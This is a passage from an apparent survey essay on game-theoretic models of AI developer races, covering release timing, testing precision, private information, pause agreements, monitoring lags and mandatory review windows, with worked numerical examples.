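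When the risks are independent, the firms play a version of the testing game, in which each does best by matching the other. If the other firm waits, waiting yields 0.349 and deploying 0.310. If the other deploys, deploying yields 0.299 and waiting 0.288. When the risks are perfectly correlated, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by deploying whatever the other does, but each gets 0.175 when both deploy and would get 0.225 if both waited. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a correlation of about 0.53.

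Correlation has this effect because a first-mover advantage helps a firm only if it has a competitor. If the rival's system turns out to be unsafe, a firm with a safe product will have the second-period market to itself whether or not it released early. The more alike the systems are, the more often that firm will face a rival whose product is also safe, and the more it gains from releasing first. Choi and colleagues expect the correlation to be high in AI, where many products build on a few similar foundation models.

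Choi and colleagues attribute the early-deployment equilibrium in the middle case to fear of missing out. Neither firm wants to deploy first, but each would deploy early if it expected the other to. In the example with independent risks, a firm should deploy early only if it thinks its rival is at least 78.5% likely to do so. A firm with no idea what its rival will do would therefore wait, whereas in the testing game it would ship. For much of their analysis, they assume that firms reach the better of the two equilibria, and they note that without this assumption races become possible over a much wider range of parameters.

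### Letting the rival find out

When tests are imperfect, a firm can learn about the safety of its own system from a rival's deployment, without taking the risk of deploying first. Suppose that 60 percent of systems are unsafe, the correlation between the safety of the two firms' systems is 0.5, and tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems. A firm whose own test finds nothing lowers its estimate of the danger from 60 percent to 31 percent. If its rival has deployed safely, the estimate falls to 11 percent. If the rival's system has failed, the estimate rises to 55 percent and the firm stays out of the market. With a test that caught 90 percent of unsafe systems, the estimate after a rival's failure would be only 29 percent and the firm would enter anyway, so it would gain less from watching its rival first.

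This creates the opposite problem from a race. Each firm may wait, hoping the other will deploy first, and then neither does, even where the two would earn more by deploying early and learning from the results. The next table shows this problem and the effect of more precise tests, using perfect correlation and *λ* = 0.6.

| *α* | *β* | Both deploy | Firm deploys, rival waits | Firm waits, rival deploys | Both wait | Equilibrium |
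|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.047 | Both deploy, which pays them best |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.112 | Both deploy, a race to the bottom |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.171 | Either both deploy or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.047 | Both wait, too little early entry |

Only the precision of testing changes across the first three rows. With a poor test, waiting isn't worth much, and the pair profits most by deploying early to find out whether their systems work. With a better test, waiting together is more profitable, but a firm that deploys while the other waits still gets 0.120, so both deploy and a race begins. With a very good test, a firm no longer gains by deploying while the other waits, and waiting becomes an equilibrium again. Better tests can therefore first cause a race and then make it avoidable.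 If the risk is lower or the first-mover advantage stronger, better tests may never make the race avoidable. At *λ* = 0.55, with the same *α* and perfect correlation, the race continues even when the test is perfect.

The last row has a weaker first-mover advantage. A firm that waits while its rival deploys would get 0.160, but a firm that deploys alone gets only 0.040, so neither wants to go first. Correlated risks strengthen the incentive to wait, because a firm learns more from its rival's deployment when their systems are alike. Firms may wait even when their risks are unrelated, since the rival may fail and leave them the whole market.

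With *L* = 1 and equal periods, Choi and colleagues sort the outcomes into three regimes. At *α* = 0.8, a race to the bottom can occur when *λ* is between 0.5 and about 0.615, where *α* equals *λ*/(2 − 2*λ*). Between about 0.615 and 0.732, the distortion is too little early entry. Above that, there is no distortion, because the danger is so great that firms would wait whether they competed or cooperated. In the first two regimes, the distortion occurs for some combinations of *β* and *ρ*, not necessarily all. The division again assumes that firms reach the better of two equilibria, and fear of missing out can still produce a race in the middle regime.

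"Too little" here means too little to maximize the firms' joint profit. The public bears the damage beyond *L*. If that damage is large enough and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, society does best when neither firm deploys early, so free-riding benefits society even though the firms don't intend it to.

### What a rival's silence means

A model with only two dates can't represent a developer wondering, week after week, why its rival hasn't released anything. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies that situation with patent races in mind. Each player has an innovation that improves in jumps at random times, and only its owner sees how good it is. Each pays a running cost to stay in the race and can stop at any moment to collect the value of its innovation, and the first to stop does better than the other.

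In the equilibrium they find, a player stops once its innovation is better than a threshold, and the threshold falls over time. The reason lies in what a player can infer from silence. If the rival hasn't stopped by time *t*, its innovation must still be below the threshold *z*(*t*). The probability that its quality is at most *y* is therefore

*F*(*t*, *y*)/*F*(*t*, *z*(*t*)),

where *F* is the distribution of quality that a player would expect at time *t* if it knew nothing about the rival's decisions.

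In a simplified example, a rival makes one improvement a month on average and releases after the fourth. If it has not released after one month, there is a 6 percent chance that it has made three improvements and needs only one more. That chance rises to 35 percent after three months without a release and 59 percent after six. As the rival becomes more likely to be close to release, the developer grows more afraid of losing the race and settles for a less polished product. The rival reasons in the same way, which gives the developer more reason to be afraid.

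Hopenhayn and Squintani find that under some regularity conditions players wait longer on average when their progress is secret than when it is public. If a developer can see that its rival is about to release, it will want to release just before. The rival knows this and wants to release earlier still, which pushes both towards very early release. Secrecy makes it harder to tell when to release to get ahead of the rival. Players with secret progress still stop waiting sooner than a team that shared its winnings would, at least when each player's innovation affects only its own payoff.

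Players in this model hide their own progress. A firm may instead hide bad news about a technology that both firms use. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) study two firms that receive independent signals about the same risky project and compete to invest first. If the signals are private, the firm that moves first has to consider whether its rival was slow or found something wrong. Economists call this a *winner's curse* because winning the race is itself a bad sign about the project.

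Suppose that two developers use the same method, which has a 40 percent chance of a serious fault, and that each developer's tests would find the fault half the time. A developer whose tests find nothing puts the risk at 25 percent. Suppose also that a rival with clean results would have released by now half the time, and that a rival that found the fault would have dropped the project without telling anyone. The rival would then be silent 50 percent of the time if the method were sound and 75 percent of the time if it were faulty. If the rival has been silent, the developer should raise its estimate of the risk to 33 percent.

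Bobtcheff and colleagues find that firms invest later when signals are more likely to be private, because they want more evidence to offset the winner's curse. Disclosure can therefore speed up a release, including a dangerous one. If the rival in the example published its clean results, the estimated risk would fall to 14 percent and the developer would have less reason to hold back. Disclosure can also prevent a dangerous release, since the developer would stop altogether if the rival published the fault.

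A developer that hears nothing from a rival may infer that the rival is nearly ready, which is a reason to hurry, or that it has found a fault, which is a reason to test more. The first inference matters more when the main secret is each company's progress, and the second when the companies' systems share weaknesses. Silence may also mean that there is no rival. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* models competitors that enter the game at secret times and reveal themselves only when they move. It finds that competitive pressure does not simply rise or fall over time, and that private information tends to reduce the profits that firms lose by racing.

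Disclosure also doesn't always make firms or society better off. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, competition uses up all the profit however much the firms disclose, so disclosure doesn't affect welfare. If one firm discloses more than the other, welfare is highest when the gap is largest, and a policy that pushes every firm to disclose more may backfire, especially if competition is severe. But their model has no catastrophe that harms outsiders, so their measure of welfare omits some of the value of disclosing a dangerous fault.

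Competition may also affect the testing itself. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, each player gathers information, in an amount its rival cannot see, before choosing between a safe action and a risky one that rewards the first mover. The paper shows that one player's investigation can encourage or discourage the other's, depending on their initial beliefs.

### Waiting for the technology to become safer

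Waiting can also help because knowledge improves with time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models states that compete to use a dangerous technology. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state has some chance of moving up one. It can use the technology at the limit of its knowledge, use a less powerful version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe and sure to succeed. Each state can see how much the other knows, so the model has no hidden types.

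Two states that are level at the second stage might both wait until one of them reaches the third. Each then has an even chance of losing, which costs it *η*/2 on average, where *η* is enmity as before. Suppose instead that one of them tries the less powerful version now. The attempt settles the race with probability *a*, and this includes a probability *d* of disaster. It gains *aη*/2 by removing the chance of losing later, and it loses *d*. Both will hold off only if

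*aη* ≤ 2*d*.

If an attempt would settle the race half the time and cause a disaster 5 percent of the time, they hold off only when enmity is 0.2 or less. Above that, each would rather risk a disaster than leave the outcome to chance.

A state that is behind can only use the technology at the limit of what it knows, where the risk is higher. If enmity is low or its technology is poor, it waits. If enmity is high and its technology has a fair chance of working, it takes the risk. In that case, the race becomes safer if the state catches up, because two evenly matched states can each hope to win later with a technology they understand better. In the one-shot models, by contrast, close races were the dangerous ones when capability was public, because developers had no second chance.

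Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the chance of disaster. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, states run a fixed risk of disaster each time they deploy their most powerful version. They never use that version before it is fully safe if the risk is above about 20 percent, but they use it at every stage if the risk is below about 17 percent. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall danger, because states become willing to use the version before it is fully safe. Further improvement then reduces the danger. A review that fixes only the most obvious faults could also increase the chance of disaster in this way.

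### What starts the clock

Qi (2026) models two frontier developers as players in a continuous-time preemption game in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period always does harm.

In Qi's model, quality improves with development time, and a higher-quality system does less damage. A firm's payoff is the value of its system at release, discounted for delay and multiplied by its market share. In the main example, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. A firm without competitors would release at time 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. A firm that fears a rival will release first is willing to release as early as 0.38, because 70 percent of the market with a crude product at that time is worth as much as 30 percent with a good one at 2.40.

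Qi concludes that both firms release together at 0.38, and treats a cluster of releases by four AI companies in November 2025 as confirmation. The payoffs do not support that conclusion, because firms that release together split the market and get about 0.153 each, while a firm that lets the other go first and releases at 2.40 gets about 0.215. The equilibrium should have one early release and one late one.

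The claim about waiting periods has a similar problem. Qi supposes that a firm must announce that its system is finished, freeze it, and wait for a fixed time Δ before release. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by Δ, so the public would get a worse system on the same date as before. But the wait delays the first and second firms' income equally, so it multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number and cancels out. Firms should therefore announce at 0.38, the point at which they would have released without the rule, and the same system comes out Δ later.

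The rule can be even weaker if firms may keep improving the system during the wait. A firm that plans to release at 0.38 can announce at 0.38 − Δ and keep working, so a wait Δ shorter than 0.38 changes nothing. A review window has an effect only if it starts at an event that a developer can't declare early, such as handing a finished model to inspectors.

The model uses a single number for both commercial quality and safety, so it cannot show what such a review window would achieve. A review is supposed to let testers find and fix faults in an AI system whose capabilities are already settled. A more capable system can also be more dangerous, but the model assumes otherwise. Qi prefers a minimum quality standard to a delay, and a standard does avoid the timing problem, provided that a regulator can measure what matters.

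### What a common delay would change

The usual argument for a common review period is that no firm can gain by going first if none is allowed to. In the example of Choi and colleagues' model with *λ* = 0.55, perfect tests and perfect correlation, a rule that keeps both firms out of the first period raises each firm's payoff from 0.175 to 0.225. If the rule binds only one firm, it shifts profit from that firm, which gets 0.090, to the other, which deploys and gets 0.260. The chance of a catastrophe in the first period remains 55 percent, because the exempt firm serves the whole market with a system that is just as likely to be unsafe.

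With independent risks, however, the same one-sided rule works, because each firm prefers to wait if it knows its rival will, and the rule gives the unbound firm that assurance. So a delay has to cover every firm in a true race, but partial coverage may be enough if the firms are only afraid of missing out. This holds for two firms. With more, a firm would need assurance about every rival that could take its market.

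A delay also postpones what developers learn from use. With perfectly correlated risks, keeping both firms out of the first period costs society one period of a safe system's benefit, worth *V*, in the cases where the systems are safe. In return, it avoids the damage *D* in the cases where they are unsafe and both firms' tests find the fault. Both tests have to find it, because a firm whose test finds nothing will deploy. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

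*λβ*²*D* > (1 − *λ*)*V*.

At *λ* = 0.6, with tests that catch 70 percent of unsafe systems, the damage from a catastrophe must be at least 1.36 times the benefit of a safe period. With tests that catch 95 percent, it need only be 0.74 times the benefit. Either condition is easy to meet for the kind of catastrophe that worries AI researchers, but would be harder to meet for ordinary faults that a company can fix soon after release. The calculation also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the damage. If it can't, early deployment is no longer useful as an experiment, and delay has less of a downside.

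Firms keep their test results private in this model. The following extension, which is not a result from the paper, requires them to share results during the delay, so that one firm's discovery of a shared fault stops both. If the tests are independent and each catches 70 percent of faults, both firms would stop for 91 percent of shared faults, compared with 49 percent without sharing. Delay would be worthwhile once the damage exceeded 0.73 times *V*, so sharing would help about as much as raising the precision of each test from 70 to 95 percent. It would also avoid part of the danger that Bobtcheff and colleagues identify, because a developer that heard good news from its rival could not release until the window closed.

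Choi and colleagues put less weight on a common delay than on liability and market structure. Liability that rises with the damage can align the firms' joint interest with society's, but it does not stop them from racing each other. To address the racing, Choi and colleagues suggest policies that weaken the first-mover advantage, such as support for open-weight models, or that encourage more varied technology, such as giving academic researchers access to computing power. They accept that governments may have little control over either, and that direct regulation of risky deployments may be necessary. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study required testing in a related paper, but they leave out competition between developers.

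None of these release dates can be converted into a number of days. The two-period model represents the length of a period only through *β*, the share of faults that testing finds, and *V*, the benefit the public forgoes while it waits. A longer window raises both. To choose a length, a regulator would need to know how quickly the discovery of faults slows as testing continues.

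## Models in which developers watch each other over time

In most of the release-timing models, a firm that learns of its rival's release can do little about it. But AI companies compete for years, and each can change course when it sees what the others are doing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Whether a pause can hold without enforcement depends on how soon a company would notice a rival breaking it and what the company could still do by then.

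### When the first deployment ends the race

In the simplest case, nobody can respond at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if its system is safe, takes the whole prize *V*. If the system is unsafe, both sides lose *D*. Safety research proceeds at a fixed rate *k*, so after a time *τ* the system is safe with probability

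*s* = 1 − *e*^(−*kτ*).

A state that deploys first expects *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*, and a state that lets its rival deploy expects −(1 − *s*)*D*. The difference is *sV* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. Each state therefore prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is above *I*/*s*, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

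For example, suppose that the chance of disaster halves every year and that *I* = 1, *D* = 10 and *V* = 3. After two years, *s* is 0.75. Deploying first is worth −1.25 and letting the rival deploy is worth −2.5, so each state would rather deploy. If both waited another year, the state that then deployed first would expect to gain 0.375. Doubling *D* changes the two-year payoffs to −3.75 and −5, but deploying first is still better by 1.25.

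Tan concludes that a bigger potential disaster does not deter states from racing, and that even a serious accident would slow the race only if governments responded by changing the payoffs. But the cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, *D* would no longer cancel. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. According to Tan, the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, and states already racing no longer have that choice.

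The result changes if each developer thinks that it is the safer one. Going first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

*D* × (own chance of a safe system − rival's chance of a safe system).

With a prize of 1, a developer in the example would prefer not to go first, because *sV* − *I* is −0.25. If it thinks its own system is 75 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 65 percent, the premium is 1 and going first becomes better by 0.75. A larger *D* now makes it more eager to deploy. Both developers can believe that their own system is safer, although at most one of them can be right. This seems to imply, though Tan does not draw the conclusion, that a safety test both developers trusted could reduce the pressure to race.

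In this model, both states would gain from a rule that kept them from deploying until the third year. The first mover's payoff would rise from −1.25 to 0.375 and the other's from −2.5 to −1.25. The delay helps because safety research continues at the rate *k* whatever the developers do, so neither can neglect it while waiting. As an extension, Tan suggests letting developers choose how much to invest in safety.

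### How far two firms go when each can see the other

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed. Either can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm that stops keeps earning profit from the technology it has. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The firms face a hazard *λ*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading technology is and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

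Suppose that a firm's rival has already stopped and the firm is considering one more small step. If it stops now, it earns its current profit *π* forever, which is worth *π*/*r* at a discount rate of *r*. Let *G* be the proportional rate at which its own progress raises its profit. A step that takes a short time *dt* changes the value of the firm by

(*π*/*r*)(*G* − *λ*)*dt*.

The firm should therefore continue only while *G* is above *λ*. If profits grow by 30 percent per unit of progress and the hazard is 20 percent, another step is worth the risk.

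Let *T* be the first point at which a firm following this rule would stop if its rival were level with it. If the firms can see each other perfectly, neither develops the technology beyond *T* in any equilibrium. Suppose that both have reached *T* and one of them stops. The other sees this immediately and stops too, because another step isn't worth the risk when its rival has stopped. The first firm can therefore expect that if it stops, it will share a safe market with an equal competitor. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival stands still, and even then it would have done better to stop. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will follow.

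The technology also gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it. A firm whose rival never started is in effect a monopolist, and it continues until *G* falls to *λ*. The paper assumes that a more advanced rival never lowers *G*, so the last firm still advancing always has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist had.

The paper's contest example shows how far apart the limits can be. The prize grows by 30 percent per unit of a firm's own progress, and the firms divide the market according to their relative technology. For two firms with equal technology, *G* is 0.8. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, it reaches 0.8 at a technology level of about 3.47. A monopolist would stop at about 1.91, where the hazard is 0.43. With one firm designated to stop first, both firms stop together at the upper limit. So even when each firm sees everything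 the other does, competition leads them to stop at a hazard nearly twice what a monopolist would accept.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose now that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The delay averages 1/*ω*, so a higher *ω* means faster news. In the numerical case in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is constant at 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Since 0.5 is less than 1, both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. As multiples of current profit, the payoffs are:

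- 1/0.1 = 10 if both firms stop now.
- 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18 if both race forever.
- 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74 for a firm that stops while its rival never does.
- 0.74 + 9.26*ω*/(*ω* + 1.35) for a firm that stops first, if its rival will stop on hearing the news.

In the last line, 9.26 is what the firm gains when its rival stops too, and the fraction discounts that gain for the delay and the chance of a disaster in the meantime. The payoff from stopping first equals the payoff from racing when *ω* is 1/15. If news travels more slowly than that, a firm gains nothing by stopping before a rival that will race until it hears the firm has stopped. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster. The firms could still reach the better equilibrium, in which both stop at the start.

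A value of 1/15 means very poor observation. News takes 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, while a disaster would strike after one unit on average if either firm kept racing, so the rival would have only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing the news before a disaster. Stopping first is still as good as racing, because a safe future is worth much more than a short race. In this example, slow news alone is unlikely to keep two rational firms racing.

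Faster news rules out endless racing, but it tempts each firm to stop second. At *ω* = 0.5, a firm that stops first gets 3.24, and a rival that keeps racing until it learns of the stop gets 5.45. Each firm would therefore like the other to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while. However, the advantage of stopping second shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, while the loss from racing on together does not. *Racing to Ruin* shows that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond *T* shrinks in proportion to the average delay. The proof requires that a rival's progress never stops reducing a firm's profit and that the hazard does not grow without limit.

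### A rival that might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In the next version of the model, each firm is rational with probability *p*. Otherwise it races forever whatever it sees, perhaps because its managers don't believe in the danger.

Two rational firms can still coordinate by stopping at an agreed date, but each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out, but its rival may turn out to be the type that never stops.

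The next table gives the payoffs when *p* is 8.3 percent, or odds of 0.09 to 1, with the other numbers unchanged.

| *ω* | Average delay | Stop at the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The columns for the agreed date and for waiting assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date, while the last two columns assume that it races until it learns of a stop.

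When news is slow, waiting for proof takes so long that a firm does better to stop on the agreed date. At *ω* = 1, proof arrives soon enough that waiting is better, so firms no longer keep the agreement. Stopping first is still too risky, which leaves racing forever as the only equilibrium. At *ω* = 2, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, which makes stopping first just worthwhile. According to *Racing to Ruin*, as news gets faster at these odds, early stopping disappears at an *ω* of about 0.43 and returns at about 1.79.

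The recovery is weak at first. At *ω* = 2, one firm can stop and the other can then stop too, but the paper's general upper bound on the probability that two rational firms race forever is as high as 90 percent.

If the speed of news is fixed instead, the outcome depends on trust. At *ω* = 0.5 there are three zones:

- If *p* is below 8.7 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
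- Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever, and both are equilibria.
- Above 17.4 percent, stopping immediately is an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds. At *p* = 50 percent the limit is 4.4 percent.

The thresholds are this low because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. The 4.4 percent figure applies only when both firms are rational. If each has a 50 percent chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is, which makes a disaster certain whatever the other does.

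### Slowing down and starting again

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and removes the danger at once. Real companies can resume work after a pause, and a released model may remain dangerous after its developer has stopped improving it. The paper's conclusion considers a hazard that, after firms stop, stays at the level the technology has reached. Firms then stop when *G* falls to *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ* is the hazard and *λ*′ is the rate at which progress increases it. With *r* = 0.1 and *λ*′ = 0.02, firms stop when *G* is 10 percent if the hazard is 0.1, but they continue until *G* is 5 percent if the hazard is 0.3, because the greater danger leaves them with less to lose.

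In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed between 0 and 1, so a firm can slow down and later speed up again. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once capability exceeds the threshold, the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap grows, and the danger remains during a pause until the threshold catches up.

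When a firm advances at full speed, its own profit rises at a rate *α* and its rival's profit falls at a smaller rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed *g*, so they are never in danger. A firm that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up.

For two firms that start on the threshold, pacing is worth *P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) times current profit. The value of racing, *R*, is harder to calculate because the hazard can increase as the firms pull away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same:

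*λ*ₑ = 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*).

The equilibria depend on how this number compares with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium patterns |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the growth in profit that the firms give up by pacing together. If the danger is below it, each firm does better by racing, even if its rival would have paced forever. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is larger because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough that both firms would prefer to pace, but too small for either to slow down if its rival always races.

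In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. From the threshold, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing about 0.345. If one firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then resuming, and 0.3448 by racing straight away. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off pacing.

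Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing is still an equilibrium at some levels of risk even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability.

Restraint is also harder to start once the technology is well above the threshold, because firms remain in danger while they wait for safety to catch up. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time.

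### The lag between internal and deployed models

In the model so far, firms see each other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals cannot see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor danger.

Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and races forever if it sees anything else. A firm that secretly switches to full speed will have gained a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* by the time its rival finds out. The rival can race in response, but it can't go faster than full speed, so the lead lasts. A longer lag makes this lead larger, and so makes restraint harder to sustain.

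The lag affects whether firms can pace only when the effective hazard is between the lower and upper cutoffs. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace however short the lag is. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag. In between, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag, *L**, provided that the hazard itself always stays below the upper cutoff. Racing is an equilibrium outcome at every lag.

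If the hazard above the threshold is constant, *L** has a simple formula. A firm that starts to race secretly gets

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − (1/*a* − 1/*b*)*e*^(−*aL*),

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *a* + *β*(1 − *g*). The maximum lag is the one at which *B*(*L*) equals the value of pacing. With the same *α*, *β*, *r* and *g* as before, it is:

| Hazard | Maximum lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
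| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a hazard of 0.6 means 6 percent a year, and pacing can continue with a lag of up to about ten and a half months. At 5 percent a year, the longest workable lag is zero, and at 9 percent it is about six years. Nobody can estimate the hazard of an AI race to within a percentage point, so the formula is no use for setting a limit in months, though it does show how strongly the limit depends on the hazard.

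### What the lag implies for review windows

Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss review windows, so this is an inference from their model. Suppose rivals learn about a model's capability only when its developer releases it, and the developer continues to work on the next model during the review. A review window of length *w* then increases the lag from *L* to *L* + *w*. If the lag was 10 months and pacing was sustainable only up to a lag of 10.5 months, a 30-day window would make pacing unsustainable, even though the rule was intended to slow the race.

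This argument uses a single lag, *L*, for both the time before a capability reaches the market and the time before rivals can see it. A longer lag postpones the cheating firm's extra profit and the extra danger, as well as the discovery of its cheating. To find out which delay matters, suppose that rivals can see internal capability after a shorter time, *M*. A firm that starts to race today has better products on the market after *L*. Its rival notices after *M*, begins to race, and has better products after *M* + *L*. The cheating firm therefore has the market advantage to itself for a time *M*. Putting this into the equations gives a payoff of *B*(*M*), which does not depend on *L*.

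On this reading, a window that delays release does not weaken restraint if it leaves rivals' information unchanged, and it can strengthen restraint if rivals learn of a model's capability sooner. If inspectors report that capability on the first day of a 60-day window, rivals learn of it about 60 days before the release. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar point about "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who follow a company's internal research, and give the example of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. They argue that companies could benefit from committing themselves to this kind of scrutiny, because it would make pacing possible under a wider range of conditions. An evaluator's findings must reach rivals in some form to change *M*.

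A window also need not allow hidden work, because the lead of (1 − *g*)*w* builds up only if the developer can train its next model unobserved while inspectors study the current one. Inspectors would notice the change of pace if they could also see how much computing power goes into new training runs, but not if the agreement let them inspect only finished models.

Openness can also increase risk. Faster news can destroy an agreement to stop when trust is low, and in the single-round race of Armstrong and colleagues, revealing capability makes close contests more dangerous. Tan argues that monitoring is reassuring while it shows that a rival is far from deployment, but that near the end of a race, a developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan does not derive this argument from the equations.

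Fudenberg and Koh analyze the lag on the assumption that an internal model does no harm before deployment. If it can do harm, a long window with unrestricted internal use hides some of the danger that the review is supposed to find.

### How much time is left to respond

Seeing a rival speed up is useful only if there is still time to act. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries and calculates how that time changes. Both countries stop improving their AI systems, but their computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes work late in the pause can catch up faster than it could have at the start, even though the gap in capability is the same.

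In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, and 5.74 months if it cheats two years in. The less time the other country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating, and the more that monitoring costs. After 18.9 months, the response time falls to 6.89 months, and the necessary monitoring costs as much as the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. The pause is also harder to sustain if the two countries have equal computing power, because the country that is behind could then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

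These figures, given in months, come from a scenario rather than measurements, and they describe how long a pause can last, not how long a review should take. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind, gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, and doubles its computing power every six months. At that rate, computing power would grow by about 12 percent during a 30-day review, so the response time would hardly change between the first day and the last.

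## What the common-knowledge assumption does

In every model so far, the players lack some fact about each other, such as a capability, a test result or a change of speed, but they share a complete description of everything else. In the one-shot races of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, that description includes every developer's enmity, the decisiveness of the race and the distribution of capability. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model keep their test results private but agree on how likely a system is to be unsafe, how many faults the tests miss and how large the loss from a catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can hide its capability until deployment, but both firms use the same function to calculate the chance of disaster from the frontier's distance above the safety threshold. If a modeller made enmity private too, the players would still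 know its distribution.

Most of the models also treat rationality as common knowledge. *Racing to Ruin* states this assumption and depends on it, because a firm that stops first relies on all the remaining firms to stop too. In another version of the model, doubt about whether a rival would ever stop can be enough to restore the endless race.

Doubts about payoffs can do similar damage, even when they are tiny.

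### A small doubt about the cost of failure

In the testing game, shipping paid 3 whatever the rival did. Suppose that it now pays 3 − *r*, where *r* is what the developer expects to lose if its product fails, minus any special gain from shipping early. (The letter *r* stood for the discount rate in the last section.) The developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival tests | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 4 | 0 |
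| **Ship** | 3 − *r* | 3 − *r* |

In the original game, *r* = 0. For the developers that were short of cash and valued shipping at 5, *r* = −2.

When *r* is common knowledge, a developer tests even if its rival ships if *r* is above 3, and ships even if its rival tests if *r* is below −1. If *r* is between these values, (Test, Test) and (Ship, Ship) are both equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the developers will reach.

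Now suppose that each developer has to estimate *r* from its own evidence, with small, independent errors. This is a *global game*, which *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines as a game where chance draws the payoffs from a class of possible games and each player observes them with some noise.

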